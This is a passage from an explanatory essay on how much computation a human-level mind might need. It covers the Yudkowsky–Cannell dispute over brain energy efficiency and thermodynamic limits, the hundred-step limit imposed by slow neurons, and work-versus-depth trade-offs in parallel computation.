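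Yudkowsky's evidence that people do such things badly comes from psychology. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Many also fail the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Yudkowsky admits that no single study shows the human mind is badly designed, and describes that conclusion as an impression one gets from long acquaintance with the field.

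These failures are hard to turn into an estimate of how much computation a better design would save. Someone who spends a minute multiplying two three-digit numbers uses at least 6 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events, while a laptop needs only a few clock cycles. But arithmetic is close to the worst task you could give a brain. Small programs that beat people at chess are a poor basis for an estimate for the same reason. The brain may waste far less when it recognises a face or follows a conversation, which a human-level mind must also do.

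Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of the brain that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that evolution was not yet running into steeply diminishing returns. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to something like the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, selection should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew until they were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

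This makes it unlikely that evolution had reached the best possible algorithm just as humans appeared. But it also suggests that hardware matters, since our ancestors' brains kept growing despite the drawbacks. Yudkowsky adds that the pressure for larger brains must have weakened recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and although childbirth limits the size of a baby's head, some people with unusually large heads were born without harming their mothers.

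Yudkowsky thinks algorithms almost certainly account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The size of an organ can change quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a human, he thinks evolution would have made that change much sooner. Cannell disagrees. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain that had about ten times as much computation to learn with. He attributes roughly a factor of three to its greater size, another factor of three to a longer childhood, and the rest to small adjustments. He thinks this increase was enough for language to emerge.

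If Cannell is right, the algorithm behind human thought is much older than humans, and evolution had far longer to improve it. Yudkowsky's argument about timing assumes that a larger brain would always have been worth the energy it used, but it might have become worthwhile only once language let people pass on what they knew. However, by Cannell's own figures, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with thinking, while a human has about 20 billion. Having more neurons is evidently not enough to produce science, though whales also lack hands. This disagreement is unsettled, so the short history of the human line is only moderate evidence that the algorithm is poor.

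Others argue that intelligence can't be very hard to build, because evolution produced it without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to build it too. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out a selection effect that complicates this argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on such a planet. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, though how weak depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

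Clever animals that are only distantly related to humans, such as crows and octopuses, are better evidence, because humans could have existed without them. They suggest that some kinds of problem-solving evolve fairly easily, but not that the last step to human intelligence was easy. All of this concerns how hard a mind is to find, and a mind that is easy to find could still need a building full of computers to run.

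### Different abilities on similar hardware

People differ greatly in ability although their brains are much alike. Yudkowsky reports a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, so size accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ. Even this correlation may partly reflect other causes, such as childhood nutrition or parasites. Von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person of his time, though his brain was apparently less than twice as large.

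So the average brain achieves far less in science than the same amount of tissue can. Something other than size must account for most of the difference, such as the fine detail of the wiring, the chemistry, or what the person has learned. This supports Byrnes's case, because von Neumann's brain worked within roughly the same limits as everyone else's. A mind that meets Byrnes's high bar may therefore need hardly any more hardware than an ordinary one.

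Differences in ability between people don't show that an ordinary mind could run on much less computing power. Healthy people's brains vary little in size, and no group of people has a thousandth of the usual number of neurons for us to compare them with. Scientific output also exaggerates differences in ability, because education, good colleagues and earlier success all add to it. Even if von Neumann's brain was in some sense ten times better at mathematics, nobody knows how to use that advantage to get ordinary ability from a brain a tenth of the size.

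### Energy and wiring

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best possible design for a conventional computer that runs on about ten watts. He means it is near the Pareto frontier, where improving one quality, such as speed, means giving up some of another, such as memory or low power. He cares about this because it affects how far AI could surpass the brain after matching it. If hardware could be a million times better than the brain, better chips could take AI far ahead, but there is much less room for that if the brain is near the limit.

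Neuroscientists have found good evidence that the brain uses space and energy sparingly. In *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin explain much of the brain's anatomy by a few rules, including to send only the information needed, send it as slowly as acceptable, and keep the wiring short. A nerve fibre that carries information twice as fast needs more than twice the space and energy, so many thin, slow fibres need less of both than a few thick, fast ones to carry the same information.

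In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimate that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Shortening the cortex's wiring or sending fewer signals along it would therefore save far more energy than making its computation more efficient.

The brain's layout is also well suited to its work. Cannell compares it with a graphics card, whose main memory is about three centimetres from its processor. He estimates that fetching all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network, about 10¹⁵ bits, uses about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each connection strength in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances. Cannell estimates that these signals amount to 10,000 times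 less data.

Cannell thinks the brain is still perhaps ten to a hundred times wider than it has to be, but that a smaller one would overheat. He calculates that if a brain a tenth as wide used the same power and could lose heat only by radiation, it would reach nearly 1,200 kelvin. His calculation assumes too little surface area. A one-litre ball has almost 0.05 square metres of surface, about five times his figure. Correcting this lowers the temperature to about 780 kelvin, or roughly 500 °C, so the smaller brain would still overheat.

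If anything, the brain's good wiring makes a mind harder to fit on a desktop computer, because a program that copies the brain's method on a graphics card still has to move the data but loses the benefit of the brain's layout. Good wiring also does not imply a good algorithm, and Cannell writes in *Brain Efficiency* that the article does not directly address software.

He makes a separate argument about the brain's algorithm in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He argues that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years trying out circuits for intelligence and found similar solutions in several distant lineages. AI researchers then arrived at the same solution, which he describes as neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference, the mathematically correct way to revise beliefs given new evidence. He concludes that anyone is unlikely to suddenly discover a method many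 orders of magnitude better.

The agreement between evolution and AI researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. Evolution could build only with neurons, so its repeated success with one method shows that the method suits neurons. The researchers borrowed neural networks from biology, and Cannell himself says they copied much of evolution's search. He admits elsewhere that his software argument is "softer and less quantitative" than his hardware argument, though he thinks his record of predicting the success of large neural networks supports it.

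Cannell also uses an analogy from video games, but it supports the opposite conclusion from Byrnes's story about the Super Nintendo. Programmers needed only a few years to discover nearly everything each new console could do. They reached the limits of the Atari 2600, released in 1977, long ago, and Cannell doubts that any engineer could get it to run a modern game engine. This is a fair caution about the 286 claim, because some tasks are too big for some machines. But the analogy has the same weakness as Byrnes's story, since the programmers already knew how to write games and nobody has yet written a human-level mind.

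### The half-million dispute

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky puts neurons and synapses 500,000 times further from the thermodynamic limit than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. In a passage that Cannell quotes to dispute, he reasons that the enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient, while a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. The software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expects it to be well under 1% efficient.

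The limit in question is Landauer's. When a computer erases a bit, it turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings have to gain some, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum for each erased bit is

energy = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In electronvolts (eV), a more convenient unit at this scale, it is 0.0185 eV.

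Cannell assumes that the brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second on ten watts. Each event then uses 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 eV, including a share of the energy needed to produce the spike, carry it along the fibre and pump the ions back. A single spike that reaches a thousand synapses uses a thousand times as much. Comparing this with the thermodynamic limit requires an assumption about how much computation a synaptic event does. Cannell treats it as multiplying two numbers at about 8-bit precision. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a pseudonymous critic, DaemonicSigil, accepts that for the sake of argument but calculates a very different minimum energy.

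| What one synaptic event has to do | Minimum energy | The brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 0.0185 eV | 34 million times as much |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 eV | 2 million times as much |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers with an analog device (Cannell) | about 10,000 eV | 60 times as much |
| The same, plus sending the signal along ordinary wires (Cannell) | about 72,000 eV | 9 times as much |

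Yudkowsky's figure of 500,000 would be right if a synaptic event did work that required erasing about 67 bits. It is therefore a reasonable comparison with the physical limit, and may even be low. Levy and Calvert, whose paper starts from the idea that evolution tends to save energy, found a gap of about 10⁸ between a cortical neuron's energy efficiency and that limit. Cannell gets a gap of less than ten because he adds two uses of energy that Landauer's principle doesn't require.

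Cannell adds energy for analog precision because a synapse represents a quantity by the number of particles that cross it, and that number varies randomly by roughly its own square root. Eight-bit precision requires 256 distinguishable levels, which takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses about 100,000, at 0.1 eV each. Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), an appeal for reviews of Cannell's claims. He asked how a synapse could be near the limit when each signal takes about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that the extra particles provide precision, and that a synapse also has to store its own strength and adjust it as the brain learns.

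That explains why an analog synapse needs many particles, but physics doesn't require synapses to be analog. DaemonicSigil's digital multiplication does the same job using 0.32 eV. The result also depends heavily on the eight bits of precision. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits for an average synapse in one part of the brain, and five bits, or 32 levels, would take only about 1,000 particles. He replies that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, so the average precision matters less than it seems.

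The energy needed to carry signals was more disputed. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from the tile before it and uses up to 1 eV to do so reliably. For the brain's wiring, at an average of ten bits per second, this comes to about one watt. DaemonicSigil objected that moving a bit doesn't erase it, and gave the example of a hard drive, which can drift through space forever without using energy to carry its data. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, including brains, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

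Steven Byrnes argued that the calculation was wrong even for conventional computers. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) quotes his explanation. Copying a bit takes energy because it reduces four possible combinations of the old and new bits (00, 01, 10 and 11) to two (00 and 11). But raising the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long raises it along the whole wire practically at once. No part of the wire holds a different bit from its neighbour, so no bit needs to be erased.

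Another commenter, spxtr, compared the bound with a real cable. A hundred metres of a commercial coaxial cable, carrying a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz, could in theory deliver about 160 billion bits per second and lose about 0.9 watts as heat. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. The cable is much too thick to wire a brain with, and spxtr agreed that the wires in real processors use 10 to 100 femtojoules. But they use that much for engineering reasons, which better engineering might remove.

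The contest organiser gave prizes to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil. The organiser had initially supported Cannell's view and had given a talk on it. By the end, he thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he described himself as a layman and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

Both men also drew conclusions about software that don't follow from the physics. Yudkowsky took the inefficiency of neurons as a sign that evolution designs things badly. But neurons use much of their energy because evolution had to make them out of proteins and salt water, which isn't evidence about how good the brain's algorithm is. Cannell argued in the comments on the prize announcement that the same process shaped the brain's hardware and its learning algorithms over the same period, so both should be efficient. That doesn't follow, because evolution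 has tested the basic machinery of the synapse in every animal with a nervous system, but has tested an algorithm for doing science only in humans.

A desktop computer couldn't take advantage of the brain's energy inefficiency, because today's graphics cards are even further from the physical limit on efficiency. Cannell estimates that a card with about the same computing throughput as the brain uses 30 times as much power. Energy also hardly matters to the cost of running a mind. Byrnes pointed out that if an AI server used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post, trying to explain Cannell's position, said it was aimed at the idea that an AI could rewrite itself to be just as smart on the equivalent of a 1998 PC, but conceded that the laws of physics alone can't rule that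 out.

### How much a better designer could save

Byrnes takes a position between the two. He expects that dropping functions such as smell would save only about a factor of two, and he agrees with Cannell that the main parts of the brain form a general-purpose learning system. But he doesn't think present-day AI already works the same way as the brain. In his reply to the prize announcement, he wrote that this disagreement affects how many graphics cards he thinks a human-level mind would need. He declined to explain his reasons because he considered the information dangerous to spread.

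The bigger unknown for Byrnes is how well the brain's algorithm suits silicon. Evolution fitted it to hardware with an enormous number of slow connections, each with its own memory. An algorithm that works very well on that hardware could run poorly on a graphics card, or it could have a simple equivalent that runs much better there. Byrnes assumes such an equivalent exists when he guesses that a sensible program would need 100 times less computation than a simulation of neurons.

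Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that evolution typically produces complicated, mysterious and efficient designs, even where a simple and inefficient one would serve human purposes almost as well or better. Birds are an example. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made the related point that a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries more passengers. The brain's complexity is therefore weak evidence that a simple design for a mind would fail.

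Kokotajlo's argument gives some hope that people can build a human-level mind, but little that it could run on a desktop computer, because the simple designs he is thinking of are inefficient. The first aeroplanes flew because an engine made up for everything their builders couldn't copy from birds. In AI, a great deal of computation would have to make up for what builders couldn't copy from the brain.

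| Machine | Saving it needs if the brain's work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Saving it needs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1.2 times | 12 times |
| Home computer from 1995 | 460,000 times | 4.6 million times |
| Fastest 286 | 28 million times | 280 million times |

The smaller savings in the table are plausible. If dropping unneeded functions saves a factor of two, a further sixfold saving would bring Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s within the graphics card's reach. Evolution probably left at least that much waste in an algorithm that was not selected for doing science. This estimate covers only arithmetic, and the card could still run short of memory or bandwidth.

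If both of Byrnes's guesses are right and the two savings multiply, for a total of 200, his ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s falls to 5 × 10¹¹. That is still about 2,300 times what the 1995 computer could do and 140,000 times what the 286 could do. The history of evolution gives a reason to expect further savings but no way to estimate them. To justify a factor in the thousands, someone would have to identify a specific way the brain's construction forces it to waste computation, and the leading candidate is the slowness of its neurons.

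## How slow neurons limit the number of steps in a thought

A neuron takes milliseconds to respond to its input, while a transistor switches in well under a billionth of a second. A brain that has to answer within a second therefore can't use a method that needs thousands of neural steps in sequence, however many neurons it has. The claim that slow parts force the brain into wasteful methods is based on this limit.

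### How long one step takes

One neural step lasts as long as it takes a spike to travel along a fibre, cross a synapse and help make the next neuron fire. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* puts the fastest transmission across a synapse at about 1 millisecond (ms) and the highest firing rate at about 1,000 spikes per second. Spikes travel at less than a metre per second in the thinnest fibres and at about 100 metres per second in thick, insulated ones. A spike could cross the 15 centimetres of a brain in 1.5 ms at the higher speed, but would need 150 ms at one metre per second. Between neighbouring cells, the longest delay is often the wait for enough input, because most synapses change a neuron's voltage only slightly and many are needed to make it fire.

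Most neurons fire much less often than they could. Lennie's energy calculation allows the average cortical neuron one spike every six seconds, though *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites the same work for a rate of a few spikes per second. Neither average measures how quickly the brain can think. When a signal passes along a chain of neurons, each needs to fire only once, so the chain's speed depends on how soon each neuron fires after the one before it. A neuron can then rest for seconds without slowing the chain.

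Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, drew attention to what this implies in 1982. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give a short version of the argument. People can name a picture, or say whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. The calculation is a single division:

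steps in sequence = duration of the mental act ÷ duration of one neural step

If a mental act takes 500 ms and each neural step takes 5 ms, the act can have at most 100 steps in sequence. The best AI programs of the time took millions of steps to do the same tasks and were much less general. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart also arrives at 100 steps, with acts of about a second and steps of 10 ms.

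Under the hundred-step limit, a mental act lasting about a second can contain only about a hundred neural steps in sequence. The figure is rough, but even if every step took only 1 ms, a second would fit a thousand steps, still far short of millions. The limit applies to serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before, and doesn't restrict how many neurons can work at the same time.

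### Recognising an animal in 150 milliseconds

Reaction times overstate how long the thinking takes, because they include the time needed to move a hand. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, avoided this problem by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for just 20 ms, and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. People got about 94% right. When there was no animal, a distinctive signal appeared over the front of the brain about 150 ms after the picture did, so the brain must have told the two kinds of picture apart by then.

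At 10 ms a step, 150 ms is only fifteen steps, and those steps have to cover everything from the eye's light-sensitive cells to the decision. Practice doesn't seem to reduce the number. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new scenes as fast as familiar ones.

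With so little time, each neuron in the pathway may be able to fire only once before the next stage has to respond. The simulations in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony* suggest that one spike per neuron can be enough for sophisticated vision if the network uses information about which neurons fire first.

Even in such a short time, later stages may be able to influence earlier ones, and neighbouring neurons may be able to influence each other. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a memory network whose neurons are connected sideways to one another, and their results indicate that it could retrieve a memory quickly even though signals have to go round loops. Many neurons in such a network are already close to firing, so a small input can take effect without having to bring each cell up from rest. The fifteen steps are therefore a rough count of stages, some of which may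 contain loops.

### What the brain does instead

Von Neumann compared the brain with the computer in *The Computer and the Brain*, lectures he left unfinished when he died in 1957. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) summarises his figures as about 10¹⁰ neurons that each took 5 ms to respond, against about 10⁴ computer components that each took a thousandth of a millisecond. The computer's parts were 5,000 times faster, but the brain had a million times as many, so it would perform 200 times as many operations per second if every part were always busy.

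He concluded that efficient natural machines tend to be wide and shallow, doing many things at once in a few steps, while efficient artificial ones tend to be narrow and deep. The 286, for example, does roughly one thing at a time, but it can do 3.6 million additions in a row in a second, a chain 36,000 times as long as the brain's hundred steps.

Von Neumann also estimated that neural circuits are precise to only about 1%. Errors can build up along a chain of calculations, so short chains would have an advantage even if neurons were faster.

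A wide, shallow machine can solve some problems by letting many units influence one another at once until they settle. Feldman and his colleagues describe a network by Gary Cottrell that works out which meaning of an ambiguous word a speaker intends. Each possible meaning has its own unit. Units for meanings that fit together strengthen one another, and units for rival meanings weaken one another. After "Bob threw a ball", the units for propelling and for a round object are the most active. If the sentence continues "for charity", the new words strengthen the unit for a dance, which weakens the unit for a round object. The unit for propelling then weakens too, because propelling doesn't fit with a dance. The network settles on the reading in which Bob hosted a dance, without trying each combination of meanings in turn.

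The brain can't shorten every computation by doing more of the steps in parallel, because it would run out of neurons. Feldman and colleagues give the example of detecting straight lines in an image with a separate unit for every line that could join two points on the retina. The retina has a million output cells, which make about 500 billion pairs of points, five times the number of neurons in the brain. They also note that a neuron can send only a few bits at each step, so it can't pass a complicated description to its neighbour. Rumelhart concludes that almost all of the brain's lasting knowledge has to be in the connections between neurons, where it can act on signals as they pass through.

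Yudkowsky suggested another way to save steps in *Cached Thoughts*, a 2007 essay mainly about how people repeat ideas they have never examined. He asked readers to imagine writing real-time programs for a hundred billion processors that each run at 100 steps per second. A programmer would rely heavily on caching, which means storing earlier results and looking them up instead of computing them again. He guessed that most human thinking consists of such lookups. For example, most adults remember that seven times eight is 56, but they have to work out 37 times 24, which takes far longer than a second.

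The animal experiments show that this can't mean a store of finished answers to particular questions. People were as fast with photographs they had never seen, for which they had no stored answer, as with ones they had studied for three weeks. The brain must store something more general, such as connections that respond to fur, eyes and legs wherever they appear. Forming these connections in advance still saves steps, but the brain has to apply them afresh to each picture. Yudkowsky's guess about most thinking is plausible in this looser sense, though he offered no measurement to support it.

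Byrnes sees the cerebellum as a third response to slow neurons. In his account, it monitors signals in other parts of the brain, learns to predict them, and sends its prediction a fraction of a second before the real signal would arrive. This would be especially useful for movement. A signal from the foot travels more than a metre to the brain, and if a runner's brain waited for it, each step would be corrected too late.

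A computer's signals travel so fast that it would have little need for such a device, except to cope with delays in a robot's body. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, but leaving it out would probably save a much smaller share of the computation, because most of those neurons are tiny cells with only about four input synapses each, compared with thousands for a typical cell in the cortex. The cerebellum may also do more than predict. The few people born without one can usually learn to walk and talk, which supports Byrnes's view, but many of them have trouble with thinking and language as well as with movement.

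### An hour of thought

The hundred-step limit applies to quick mental acts. An hour of deliberation allows 360,000 neural steps in sequence, and a mathematician who spends 2,000 hours on a proof has time for 720 million. People can therefore follow long chains of reasoning, but slow neurons make this take a long time.

People also can't use all those steps as freely as a computer uses its clock ticks. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, in *The human Turing machine* (2011), propose that conscious reasoning is a slow program whose individual steps are each massively parallel. They build on earlier theories that describe thinking as a series of "productions", rules that each consist of a condition and an action. In their proposal, one cycle works like this:

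1. Neurons that carry sensory information and neurons that hold short-term memories send signals to many groups of neurons at once, each of which represents a possible next operation.
2. The groups build up activity and suppress one another, like runners in a race who can also slow their rivals down.
3. The first group to reach a threshold wins, and its operation takes effect. It may move the eyes, shift attention or change what is in short-term memory.
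4. The changed memory gives a different set of operations the advantage, and the next race begins.

Zylberberg and his colleagues give the example of a task with two decisions. A person watches a patch of moving dots and uses the direction of their drift to decide which of two other patches to look at next. The person then has to move their eyes in the direction of the dots in that second patch. The first decision has to finish, or nearly finish, before the second can properly begin. Each race also ends in an all-or-nothing result, which the researchers suggest may help to stop noise from building up over many operations. If so, imprecise neurons can support long chains of steps, but each step requires a whole race.

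The evidence for a bottleneck comes from people doing two simple tasks at once. Even when one task uses sight and the other hearing, and each needs a different response, people finish the second task late if they have to start it during the first. The bottleneck isn't absolute, because when people add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5, they seem to start comparing before they have finished adding. The theory remains mostly a sketch, although a detailed simulation with spiking neurons has carried out two independent tasks in sequence and reproduced many of the delays and errors that people show.

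Byrnes guesses that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. At that rate, an hour contains about 12,000 thoughts, each taking thirty neural steps. A machine that could perform the same operations without waiting for slow neurons to compete might get through the same sequence of thoughts much faster.

Zheng and Meister found a similarly slow pace when they measured how much information people's behavior contains. A skilled typist produces about ten characters per second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise its arrangement, which is one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, or 65 bits. One of the fastest solvers memorised it within 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Champions at memorising packs of cards reach about 18 bits per second.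 Most people are probably slower than these experts.

The senses take in vastly more than the 10 bits per second that a person produces. Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, and that a single cortical neuron can transmit about as much as the whole person produces. They consider the gap between input and output unexplained and ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bits per second.

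The gap doesn't measure waste. The figure of 10 bits counts only the differences that matter to the task, so it ignores how hard the typist hits each key, and it also leaves out the work of deciding what to do. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, whether the choice took a second or an hour. GPT-3 likewise performs hundreds of billions of operations for each fragment of a word it writes, and the fragment carries only a few bits. The slow pace of behavior makes it more plausible that a much smaller machine could do the job, but it doesn't show how to build one.

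### What counts as a step

Researchers first used the hundred-step limit in a dispute about whether the mind works like a conventional computer program that manipulates symbols. Feldman and Rumelhart thought the limit was evidence against that view. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They replied, as quoted by Chater and Oaksford, that the limit rules out only the "absurd" idea that the brain runs such a program in the way an electronic computer would.

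The philosopher Ron Mallon explains in his lecture notes that a step has no fixed size. Pressing a button to print a document can count as one step or as thousands, one for each letter the printer produces. He adds that programs which manipulate symbols can also do many things in parallel.

Neither point changes how many neurons can fire in sequence in a second, but both weaken any conclusion about how simple a quick thought must be, because a single neural step might involve a lot of computation. The network that Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate one cortical cell needed seven layers. If the brain uses all that depth, a chain of a hundred neurons could be equivalent to 700 layers. Even if it doesn't, a hundred steps is not obviously a severe limit. GPT-3 has 96 layers, although the chips it runs on could compute far more than that in a second.

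The size of a step also matters when people compare clock rates. Rumelhart puts computer components at a million times the speed of neurons, and Nautilus puts the difference at ten million. But in each 10 ms step, the brain handles between 10¹¹ and 10¹² synaptic events, if the lower estimates of its total are right. A computer running a human-level mind therefore wouldn't necessarily think millions of times faster than a person, or be able to do the same thinking on a tiny fraction of the hardware. An RTX 4090 at peak speed needs between 1 and 12 ms to do as many operations as the brain handles synaptic events in one step. Reading 10 GB of stored knowledge from its memory takes another 10 ms, unless the card can do both at once.

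So a graphics card that copied the brain's steps, each with many operations in parallel, would run them at roughly the brain's pace, even though its clock ticks about 25 million times during each step. The card's speed would be an advantage only for a program that did much less at each step. Such a program would help a desktop machine only if it could reach the same answer with fewer operations in total, despite taking more steps.

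## When a limit on sequential steps raises the total work

A processor that does one thing at a time would be far slower than a graphics card at copying the brain's steps. Suppose one core of a desktop processor does five billion operations a second, one after another. By the lower estimates, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, spread over a hundred trillion synapses. If each event takes one operation, the core needs between half an hour and five and a half hours to reproduce one second of brain activity.

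Two numbers describe a computation of this kind. Its total work, W, is the number of operations it performs, whether in sequence or side by side. Its serial depth, D, is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. In 1974 Richard Brent showed how the two determine the running time on p processors, if each processor does one operation per tick:

time ≤ W/p + D

Zadeh and Santucci (2017) give a short proof in *CME 323*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. They sort the operations into D levels, so that each operation depends only on results from earlier levels. A level with m operations takes m/p ticks, rounded up, so at most m/p + 1. Adding these up gives the bound, W/p + D. The time also can't be less than W/p or D (*High-Performance Parallel Graph Coloring with Strong Guarantees on Work, Depth, and Quality*, 2020), so the bound is at most twice the actual time.

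An RTX 4090 at peak speed does about 33,000 operations per tick (p). If one second of the brain's work takes 10¹⁴ operations (W) in 100 sequential steps (D), then W/p is about three billion ticks, or 1.2 seconds. The sequential steps add only 40 nanoseconds, so any significant saving has to come from a method with a smaller W and a longer chain of steps.

### What a shallow method costs

Adding up 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 sequential steps. You can also add them in pairs, then add the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on. If the additions in each round happen at the same time, this takes ten steps, and the total is still 999 additions. For some problems, though, no method reduces the number of sequential steps without increasing the total work.

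Adding two long binary numbers can be sped up with nearly as little extra work. The school method goes from right to left, and each column needs the carry from the column before. For two 64-digit numbers, a circuit that works this way needs about 320 logic gates, and the longest chain passes through about 128 of them. Brent and H. T. Kung published a design with a shorter chain in 1982. For each column, their circuit computes whether the two digits produce a carry themselves and whether they would pass on a carry from the right. It then combines these results for blocks of two columns, four columns, eight and so on, until it has computed every carry. This takes about 550 gates, not quite twice as many, but the longest chain is only about 24 gates, roughly a fifth as long.

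Following links is very different. Suppose a table has a million entries, each containing the number of another entry. You start at one entry, go to the entry it points to, and continue until you have followed 1,000 links. A serial machine does this with 1,000 lookups.

A machine that has time for only ten or so sequential steps can use pointer doubling. In the first round, it replaces every link in the table with that link's own destination, so each entry now points two links ahead. Each later round doubles the distance, so after ten rounds every entry points 1,024 links ahead. (To stop at exactly 1,000, the machine combines jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8.) Each round updates a million entries, so the method takes about ten million lookups in total, 10,000 times as many as the serial method.

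The waste comes from not knowing in advance which entries will matter. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) makes this precise with an example involving three people. Xavier has a number, Grace has a table that converts it to a second number, and Faye has a table for looking up that second number. If Faye has to send her message before she knows which entry Xavier will need, she must send nearly her whole table. A shorter message would leave Xavier unable to tell many different tables apart.

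The penalty of 10,000 also applies only if a single answer is wanted. Pointer doubling finds the destination from every starting point at once, using ten lookups for each. If the links never change, a machine can keep the finished table and answer any later question with a single lookup. Yudkowsky thinks the brain relies on this kind of caching.

Parity is the standard example of a problem where limiting sequential steps enormously raises the total work. Computing it means determining whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. For 64 digits, a circuit of AND and OR gates can do this with about 190 gates in twelve levels, if negation is free. With only two levels, it needs a separate gate for each of the 2⁶³ (about nine billion billion) strings with an odd number of 1s. In 1986 Johan Håstad proved that for any fixed number of levels, the number of gates must grow exponentially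 with a power of the number of digits, even if each gate can take any number of inputs.

This penalty falls very quickly as levels are added. A three-level circuit that splits the 64 digits into eight groups of eight needs only about 2,200 gates. With a hundred levels, one for each step the brain is allowed, computing parity takes no extra gates on any input a brain could receive.

AND and OR gates are also a poor model of neurons. A threshold unit, which switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, is a closer model. Threshold units can compute the parity of 64 digits in two levels with 65 units. The first 64 units detect whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to 64. The last unit adds their outputs with alternating signs, so three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

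| Task | Deeper method | Shallower method | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1,000 numbers | 999 additions, 999 deep | 999 additions, 10 deep | none |
| Add two 64-digit binary numbers | 320 gates, 128 deep | 550 gates, 24 deep | 1.7 times |
| Follow 1,000 links among a million | 1,000 lookups, 1,000 deep | 10 million lookups, 10 rounds | 10,000 times |
| Parity of 64 digits, AND/OR gates | 190 gates, 12 deep | 9 × 10¹⁸ gates, 2 deep | 5 × 10¹⁶ times |

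So a limit on sequential steps can raise the total work by almost nothing or by an astronomical amount, depending on the task. Nobody has proved anything like Håstad's theorem for general circuits of threshold units, the kind most relevant to the brain. Most theorists expect that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time can't be solved by shallow threshold circuits of a reasonable size, but Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) have to assume this in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*.

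### Deep and shallow neural networks

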